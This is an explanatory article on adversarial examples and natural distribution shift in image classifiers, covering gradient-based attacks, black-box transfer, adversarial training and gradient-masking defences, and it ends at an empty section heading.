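# Adversarial examples and natural distribution shift as failure modes of neural networks

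## Two ways an image classifier fails, and the terms used to describe them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "alligator" or "banana". Since about 2012 the best ones have been neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. A network can do very well on photographs held back for testing and still fail in two other situations. It can misclassify an adversarial example, which is a picture that someone has altered by a small perturbation computed to make the network err, though a person would still give the picture its original label. It can also fail under distribution shift, when pictures differ from its training data without deliberate tampering, perhaps because of fog, blur or an unusual background.

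In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a network from 2012, had classified correctly. AlexNet then classified the altered photographs as "ostrich". For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary, unedited photographs that ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, misclassified. In one, it classified a dragonfly as a banana, presumably because a yellow shovel lay nearby. The 2021 version of *Natural Adversarial Examples* includes another dragonfly, which ResNet-50 classified as a manhole cover with 99% confidence, and a swimming alligator that was classified as a hummingbird in one frame and an obelisk in another.

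Subtracting the perturbation from the ostrich picture restores the correct answer, but the dragonfly photograph has no perturbation to subtract. Causing the first error also required a computation on the network, whereas anyone with a camera could cause the second by accident.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each grey pixel or three (red, green and blue) for each coloured one. They usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Three collections of images recur throughout the literature:

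- MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck; as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets out, each image takes up 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet is far larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe its standard version: photographs from Flickr and other search engines that people labelled by hand with one of 1,000 classes, 1,431,167 images in the 2012 edition.

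An image of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier is a function from that space to labels. A neural network first computes a score for every class. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. The loss measures how bad that answer is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

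Training lowers the loss in steps. Each step uses a gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each of the network's weights were nudged separately. Most attackers find their perturbations by holding the weights fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the pixels instead.

As a small example, suppose an image has four pixels with the values 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and a classifier labels it "cat" or "dog". The classifier's cat score minus its dog score equals the first pixel minus the second plus the third minus the fourth. This difference is 0.3, so the classifier answers "cat" with a probability of 57%, and the loss is 0.55 if "cat" is correct. The gradient of the loss is negative for the first and third pixels and positive for the second and fourth, so an attacker lowers the first and third by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.1. The pixels are now 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6,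 and the difference is −0.1. The classifier answers "dog", and the loss rises to 0.74.

### What test accuracy covers

Developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images outside its training set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses this accuracy as P(f(x) = y), the probability that the classifier f gives the right label y to an image x, where x and y come from the same distribution D as the training data. The paper reports error rates on ImageNet's ordinary test images of 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50, counting only the top answer.

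Training and test data may come from different distributions unless a dataset's creators prevent it. The American standards agency NIST originally meant its training digits to come from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students, whose writing was messier. A classifier's score would then have depended on this difference in handwriting as well as on how well it had learned to read digits. LeCun and his co-authors used equal parts of both sources in the training set and the test set, with no writer appearing in both. This removed what is now called a distribution shift. Many other test sets are built to avoid such a shift. For example, Krizhevsky and his collaborators drew CIFAR-10's test images at random, 1,000 from each class.

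Given such a split, test accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy on new data from D. A classifier that is right on 95% of 10,000 test images will score very close to 95% on another large sample from D, since the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points. Test accuracy does not guarantee similar performance outside D, such as on high-school students' digits when the training digits all came from clerks, or on an alligator photographed from an angle that the training set lacks.

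Test accuracy also does not measure errors on images that D almost never produces. It is an average over the images that D does produce, which fill almost none of the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier could misclassify such an image right beside every test image and lose no accuracy.

### How large a change is

Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation with two norms from the ℓp family. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

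The attack on the four-pixel image changed every value by 0.1, so its ℓ∞ size is 0.1 and its ℓ2 size is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. If the attacker had instead lowered only the first pixel, by 0.2, the ℓ2 size would still be 0.2 and the ℓ∞ size would double to 0.2. But this attack would fail, because it reduces the cat score's lead by less and leaves the cat score ahead by 0.1.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. A common choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74.

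A budget is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. In a white-box threat model, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box threat model, the attacker lacks the weights and may have to rely on transfer, the tendency of an input crafted or selected against one model to fool another.

Researchers have disagreed for years about how realistic these attacks are. Hendrycks and colleagues take up an objection by Justin Gilmer and others that real attackers can often submit any input they like, so few are bound by a limit of eight steps per pixel. The objection matters when ℓp results are used to draw conclusions about security. It is weaker against using tiny perturbations to probe a classifier, since a change that no viewer notices should not alter the label, whether or not an attacker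 would use it.

### Average case and worst case

If a coin toss, rather than an attacker, decides whether each of the four pixel values goes up or down by 0.1, sixteen patterns are equally likely. Only the one the attacker computed changes the classifier's answer from cat to dog. The classifier is therefore right 15 times out of 16 on average under random changes, but always wrong on this image against an attacker limited to changes of the same size. The two figures differ only because the first averages over the possible changes and the second takes the worst one.

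Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state the contrast in terms of the error set E, the set of all points in pixel space that the classifier gets wrong:

- Corruption robustness is P(x ∉ E), where x is a randomly degraded image, for instance a test image plus noise. It is the probability that such an image does not land on an error.
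- Adversarial robustness is P(d(x, E) > ε), where x is a clean image and d(x, E) is its distance to the nearest error. It is the probability that no error lies within the budget.

The nearest error to the toy image is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.075, within the budget of 0.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich make the same distinction between average-case performance on corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier and worst-case performance on small perturbations tailored to it. Read literally, their worst-case formula uses one perturbation for all images. The definition from Ford and colleagues allows a different perturbation for each image, which is how most attacks work.

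Real networks can do far worse in the worst case than on average. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Crafted changes about sixteen times smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%. They pictured the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits but optimisation finds easily.

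If no error lies within ε of an image, no random change smaller than ε can cause one, so within a fixed budget the worst case is the stricter test. But ordinary corruptions are often much larger than the budget. Ford and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of 5.54, more than three times the farthest an attacker can move it with a budget of 8/255. Fog or heavy blur may move it further still. Neither kind of robustness therefore guarantees the other, and whether they go together in practice has to be shown by argument or experiment.

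Nobody can compute the distance to the nearest error exactly for a large network. Researchers instead run attacks and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. This is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may lower it. Robustness can also be defined without a fixed budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines it as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's own answer, and defines a separate measure for random uniform noise.

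These definitions also differ over what counts as an error. Ford and colleagues assume that an altered image keeps the label of the original. That is safe for changes nobody can see, but a large enough change can turn a handwritten 4 into a 9, and a classifier that then answers "9" is right. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes a definition based on the original's label from one based on the true label of the altered input. A perfect classifier has no adversarial risk under the second definition, but it can fail under the first if the allowed change is large enough to alter what the picture shows. Most experimenters use the original label and allow only small changes, for which the choice of definition makes little difference.

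### Who or what chooses the input

Many test inputs fall between the ostrich and the dragonfly, and they differ in how much the model under test influences their selection. For a crafted perturbation, an optimisation procedure chooses the change, usually with the model's gradients and separately for each image, so the model's weaknesses almost completely determine the input.

In an algorithmic corruption, a program degrades existing images, often with some randomness. Researchers choose the types of degradation (such as noise, blur, fog and compression) and their severity, without searching for changes that fool a particular model. Every model is tested on the same corrupted images. This is a synthetic shift, meaning a distribution shift produced by modifying existing images.

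Photographs selected for their difficulty are harder to categorize. They count as a natural shift because nobody modifies them, but a model is used to select them. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtration. They discarded every candidate photograph that ResNet-50 models classified correctly, then picked clear images from the rest by eye. They call the selected images natural adversarial examples, where "adversarial" refers only to the selection. ResNet-50's near-zero accuracy on these images results from the filtering and doesn't show how often such photographs occur. The accuracy of models that weren't used in the filtering is more informative.

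When a test set is built from newly collected photographs, the model plays no part in choosing the images. Photographers take the pictures for their own reasons, and researchers select them by rules about source, date or subject without checking which ones a classifier gets wrong. Accuracy measured this way comes closest to what a user would experience, although the selection rules still affect it.

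### The disputed question

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". If a model misclassifies even a modest share of the noisy versions of a photograph, they argue, some misclassified images must be very close to the photograph itself. They expect work on either problem to help with the other, and recommend testing proposed defences against attacks on corrupted images too. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it and recomputes those alterations as the model learns. They found that it hardly helped on their unedited photographs.

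Researchers have studied these failures in several ways. Attack experiments and tests of defences measure how badly a classifier can fail in the worst case, and mathematical arguments show how errors on nearby images follow from ordinary errors. Other researchers alter textures and fine patterns to find out what a classifier has learned to rely on, or measure accuracy on corrupted, filtered and newly collected images, sometimes across many models. Others train a model to resist one failure and then measure the other, compare classifiers with human viewers, or examine records of systems in use. Broadly, the mathematics and the noise experiments link the two failures, while the comparisons on real photographs show that robustness to one gives little robustness to the other.

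Both sets of findings could be correct. Noisy copies of a photograph surround it in pixel space, so the distance to the nearest error can matter for both noise and attacks. A new photograph of a dragonfly is not a slightly altered copy of any training image, so a wider margin around the training images may not help the network classify it. Even if the two failures share a cause, the same remedy may not fix both. A network might fail in both situations because it relies on superficial patterns, but adversarial training might remove its reliance only on those that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and the yellow of the shovel could still mislead it as much as before.

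## Attack experiments: how adversarial examples were found and are made

### Spam filters and PDF malware

Spammers were altering messages to mislead classifiers years before anyone tried it on photographs. A simple spam filter gives each word in a message a weight and adds up the weights. A spammer can lower the total by misspelling words that count heavily against the message, or by adding words typical of ordinary mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the first research on such tricks to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get spam past a linear filter and leave it readable. By 2010 defenders had responded by developing filters that spread the weight over more words, which forced spammers to make more edits.

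In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear classifier that detected malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of those files past it. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the classifier. Biggio and Roli reply that the strategy only suited linear classifiers. In a nonlinear one, the importance of a feature changes from input to input, so an attacker has to work it out at each point, which can be done with the gradient.

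In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) turned this idea into an algorithm. Their classifiers compute a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input and searches within a maximum distance of it for the input with the lowest score. The program takes a small step against the gradient of g, moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region if the step took it outside, and repeats until the score stops falling. An optional "mimicry" term also pulls the input towards known legitimate examples.

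They first tried the attack on MNIST digits, against a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The SVM classified an altered 3 as a 7, although the image looked only faintly like a 7. When the attack included the mimicry term, the altered image looked like a blend of the two digits. The changes were visible in both cases, but a spammer would not have needed to hide them.

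The malware test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, each described by how often about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. The attacker could only add keywords, because deleting an object can corrupt the file. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, the linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Small neural networks were at first much harder to evade, because their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files and the attack program had no slope to follow. Evasion succeeded far more often once the mimicry term supplied a direction, so the networks' apparent robustness had come partly from a weakness in the attack.

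Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the type of classifier but had neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target, then crafted files to evade the surrogate. These files evaded the target only slightly less often than files crafted with full knowledge of it.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

Szegedy and his co-authors reached gradient-based attacks in the same year from a different direction. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing a network's answer would require visible changes to the object or its background. Szegedy and colleagues took an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

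minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The second condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is small when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation is penalised. If c is too high, the image changes too little to alter the network's label, and if c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. They searched over values of c and solved each problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses gradients from earlier steps to estimate how the function curves. They describe looking for the smallest c that works, but with the formula as printed, the largest one should give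 the smallest perturbation. Since a network's loss has many local minima, the result only approximates the smallest change.

The method succeeded on every sample tested, for every network. Over 64 randomly chosen AlexNet images, the average distortion was 0.006508, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is less than two of the 255 steps. The method also worked against a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabeled YouTube images.

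In their MNIST experiments, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units made no errors on training digits with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, but crafted changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify all of them. Fooling a linear classifier trained with a very strong penalty on large weights took changes of 0.14, but that classifier also misclassified 20% of unaltered test digits.

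Biggio and Roli call the two 2013 papers a "parallel discovery" and complain that later authors date the field from the work on deep networks. They are defending their own priority, but the published work supports them on several points. Biggio and colleagues had already used gradients to attack nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, with a projection step and a surrogate model. Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and showed that large image networks misclassify images that people cannot tell from the originals. Nothing in the earlier work on spam and malware had suggested that misclassified inputs would be so close to the originals.

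Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces an error, which measures how sensitive a network is. Biggio and colleagues instead limited how much an input could change and looked for the most confident error within that limit, because a defender can slightly move the threshold to catch an input that barely crosses the boundary. Most later tests of defences also limit the size of the change.

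### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each model on the digits crafted against the others. When the changes were just large enough to fool the network they were crafted against, few of the digits also fooled another network. A network with two layers of 200 units misclassified 6.6% of the digits crafted against the 100-unit network, and the 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of those crafted against the 200-unit one. Both had classified the unaltered versions of all these digits correctly. Each network misclassified about 47–48% of the digits crafted against the strongly penalised linear classifier, but the changes to those digits were more than twice as large.

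The strongly penalised classifier misclassified 21.1% of the digits crafted against the 100-unit network, but this is not evidence of substantial transfer, because the classifier also misclassified 21.2% of the same digits unaltered.

To see whether transfer depended on shared training data, they split MNIST's 60,000 training images into halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other half. Each row below gives the error rates of all three networks on one set of altered test digits.

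| Alteration | Average size | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted against A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Crafted against B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Crafted against C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Crafted against A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Crafted against B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
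| Crafted against C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Network C was trained on none of network A's images, and it misclassified only 5.9% of the digits perturbed to fool A. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, without using C, its error rate rose to 43%. Random noise of that size produced an error rate of only 2.7%. The smallest perturbations only just cross the decision boundary of the network they target, and going further in the same direction often crosses another network's boundary too. This transfer between networks makes it hard to dismiss adversarial examples as accidents of a single training run.

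### Many small changes in one direction

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

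w·η = ε‖w‖₁ when η = ε sign(w)

Here ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the shift is εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε.

Suppose a linear classifier labels images as "cat" or "dog", and each image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. The classifier subtracts the dog score from the cat score, and every weight in this difference is either 0.05 or −0.05, so the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 153.6. If the difference is 3 for some image, the classifier answers "cat" with a probability of 95%. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can lower the difference by 8/255 × 153.6, or about 4.8, to −1.8. The classifier then answers "dog" with a probability of 86%. With four inputs and weights of the same size, the attacker could lower the difference by only 0.006.

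If the direction of each change is instead chosen by coin toss, most of the 3,072 small effects cancel. The difference then typically moves by about 0.09, and the chance that it falls by the required 3 is less than one in 10²⁵⁰.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks behave similarly, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They treated the loss J as if it were linear around the image and applied the same rule:

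η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation, while L-BFGS needs many. The attack on the four-pixel image used this method with ε = 0.1.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact. One such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% at ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read. At the same ε, a maxout network, a type of deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, with pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. The high error rates produced by this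 single crude step are evidence for the linear account.

Szegedy and colleagues compared their "pockets" of errors to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but take up no space. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by slowly increasing ε along the gradient-sign direction for one digit. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers filled long, unbroken ranges of ε. They argued that an attacker needs the right direction and a large enough step, and that the exact point hardly matters.

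The cat-and-dog classifier shows how both groups' observations can be true. Its "dog" region fills half of all space, yet random changes within the budget would almost never move the cat image into it. So even if random noise seldom causes errors, that isn't evidence that the errors lie in tiny pockets.

The linear account also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the wrong answers of different models on digits altered to fool a maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier also made an error, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored reference points, made an error, it did so 54.3%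 of the time. They acknowledge that the linear account leaves some shared errors unexplained. A later explanation is that models learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

Treating a network as linear becomes less accurate as the perturbation budget grows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the match between perturbation and gradient weakened as they allowed larger changes. A single gradient step would be the best possible attack on a truly linear network, but in practice attacks that take several steps work better.

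### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the fast gradient sign method into small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They tested both versions on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Google's Inception v3 network. The single-step attack halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, a change of at most 2 out of 255 per pixel. Raising the budget to 32 hardly increased the damage, because the method changes every pixel by the full budget and so mostly adds coarse noise. The iterative version caused more errors at every budget below 48, with finer changes that left the picture recognisable.

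They also ran a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong answer. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They therefore targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which can change the label from a dog to an aeroplane. This attack made most of the network's correct answers wrong, even at fairly small budgets.

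Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point and made the procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), their standard attack. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
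4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and if resources allow, start again from another random image.

In symbols, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where L is the loss and Π is the projection in step 4. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The pixel may start at 105 and move to 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. If the other pixels have meanwhile changed enough to reverse the sign of its gradient, it then moves back to 106. A single-step attack cannot make such corrections.

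Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs towards a higher loss (the "descent" refers to the negative of the loss), and it could get stuck at a poor local maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those attacks too.

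This gave researchers a practical reason to use PGD for measuring robust accuracy and for adversarial training. But the conjecture covers only attacks that follow gradients, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. The flat scores in the PDF experiments show that following a gradient can fail even when errors are close by. An earlier algorithm by Biggio and colleagues also used small steps and projection, and Biggio and Roli count it among the ideas that deep-learning researchers rediscovered.

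### Attacks without the weights

All these methods need the classifier's gradients, which a company does not reveal when it runs the classifier on its own servers. If the service returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient through queries. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly and measures how much the probability of the correct class changes. Repeating this for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image takes at least 3,072 queries for one gradient. A 20-step attack would need more than 61,000 queries per image, so practical query attacks have to use fewer.

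An attacker can also train a substitute model and rely on transfer. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this works even when the target returns only a label. To attack a digit classifier, they started with about ten images of each digit, asked the target to label them, and trained a substitute on those labels. They then altered each image slightly in the direction that changed the substitute's output for the target's label fastest, asked the target to label the new images, and retrained the substitute. After a few rounds, they crafted adversarial examples against the substitute and sent them to the target.

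The choice of queries mattered much more than the substitute's architecture. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise, the substitutes failed to learn. The attack needs a substitute whose boundaries are in roughly the same places as the target's, so the substitute can be a less accurate classifier.

Researchers attacked models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the crafted inputs, respectively. The researchers had trained these models themselves through the companies' services. The 2018 paper *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* distinguishes such models from the companies' own products and describes an attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data.

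Adversarial examples can transfer between models of different types. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained several types of classifier on MNIST and exchanged adversarial examples between them. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the digits crafted against logistic regression, a linear classifier. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were crafted against. But when both models were deep networks, trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits, at least 49% of the examples transferred. The perturbations in that test were large (ε = 0.3), so the rate is not comparable with the few per cent that Szegedy and colleagues found for the smallest effective changes.

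The same paper reports that 800 queries were enough to train the substitutes for the Amazon and Google attacks. Once trained, a substitute can be used to make any number of adversarial images without further queries. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects that the method becomes too expensive for very large models, since only a handful of companies could train a copy of the language model GPT-3. This objection is strongest when the substitute must closely imitate the target. If it only has to share some of the target's errors, a much smaller model may be enough, though the experiments with digit classifiers cannot show how much smaller.

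### What a successful attack establishes

A successful attack proves that the network makes an error within the perturbation budget around an image, and anyone with access to the network can verify this by running it on the altered image. A failed attack does not prove that no such error exists, so robust accuracy measured by attacks is only an upper bound on the true value. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes 29 attack methods for images alone.

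An attack's success rate also does not measure how often a classifier would meet such inputs if nobody were trying to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the probability is extremely low, but said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. That frequency hardly matters for a spam filter or malware detector, because people have a motive to produce the inputs, but it matters a great deal when the inputs come from a camera in fog and nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

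We also can't infer how often a classifier will err in ordinary use from how much of pixel space it gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST maxout network 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them. Errors are evidently common far from the training data, but handwritten digits don't resemble random noise.

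## Defence tests: how much crafted perturbation classifiers now withstand

### Training a network on attacks against it

The most successful defence so far is to attack a network while it is still learning. Adversarial training replaces each training image with a perturbed version, computed against the network's current weights, and keeps the original label. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single optimisation problem:

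min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, E is the average over images x and labels y from the data distribution, and S is the set of allowed changes, for instance every δ with an ℓ∞ size of at most 8/255. The inner maximum is an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training with the loss computed on the attacked images. If that loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. In practice an attack only approximates the inner maximum, so a stronger attack may still fool a network whose training loss is low.

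For CIFAR-10, one training step went like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent (PGD) on each image, with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient. The next batch needs new perturbations, because the weights have changed.

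In the four-pixel cat example, the classifier's weights were 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the attack reduced the cat score's lead from 0.3 to −0.1. One training step on the attacked image, with a step size of 1, changes the weights to about 1.26, −0.74, 1.26 and −0.69. The cat score then leads by 0.88 on the original image and by 0.48 on the worst image within the budget, so the attack fails. The step also raises the cat score's lead on nearly every other picture, including pictures of dogs, so later steps on dog pictures have to correct for this.

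Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that step 4 lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in practice.

With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, and the network classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step attack. The MNIST network did much better, classifying 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

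### What the protection costs

In adversarial training, each attack step requires another gradient computation before the weights can be updated. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The network also has to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks, which could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Keeping the whole box of perturbed images around each original on the correct side requires a more complicated decision boundary than separating the originals alone.

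Adversarially trained models are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts. Where the architectures matched exactly, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. The ordinary models' accuracies came from published papers and model collections, so differences in training recipes also affect the gap. One robust ImageNet model was even 0.39 points more accurate than its counterpart. But *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a similar loss, about ten points on ImageNet, when the same researchers trained networks both ways.

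One likely reason is that adversarial training penalises a network for using non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse within the budget, even if those features help on ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another reason based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features to produce a large false signal in one of them. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, adversarial training reduced the overlap. If it does the same in image classifiers, it leaves room for fewer features. Their evidence for a real network, ResNet-18, is indirect, because nobody can measure superposition there directly.

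### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many early defences needed much less computation and seemed to work better. Most made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's errors, a problem researchers call gradient masking. The PDF classifiers with flat scores did this by accident.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that it was the leading defence until Carlini and Wagner defeated it, in less than a year. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

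Some of the defences put a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels, in front of the network. An attacker can run the image through that step as usual and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others resized the image at random or switched off random parts of the network, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws to recover a usable direction. Both methods are simple but require knowing what the defence does, so standard attacks alone are not a serious test of a defence.

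Weak testing has produced some impossible results. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.7. The paper tested only against the single-step fast gradient sign method. An attacker who can change every pixel by a little more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

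Adversarial training can itself mask gradients if the training attack is too weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with the single-step attack kept 61.58% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, it classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but none under a strong attack. The network had learned to resist the single-step attack used in training, but not longer searches for errors.

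### A common test

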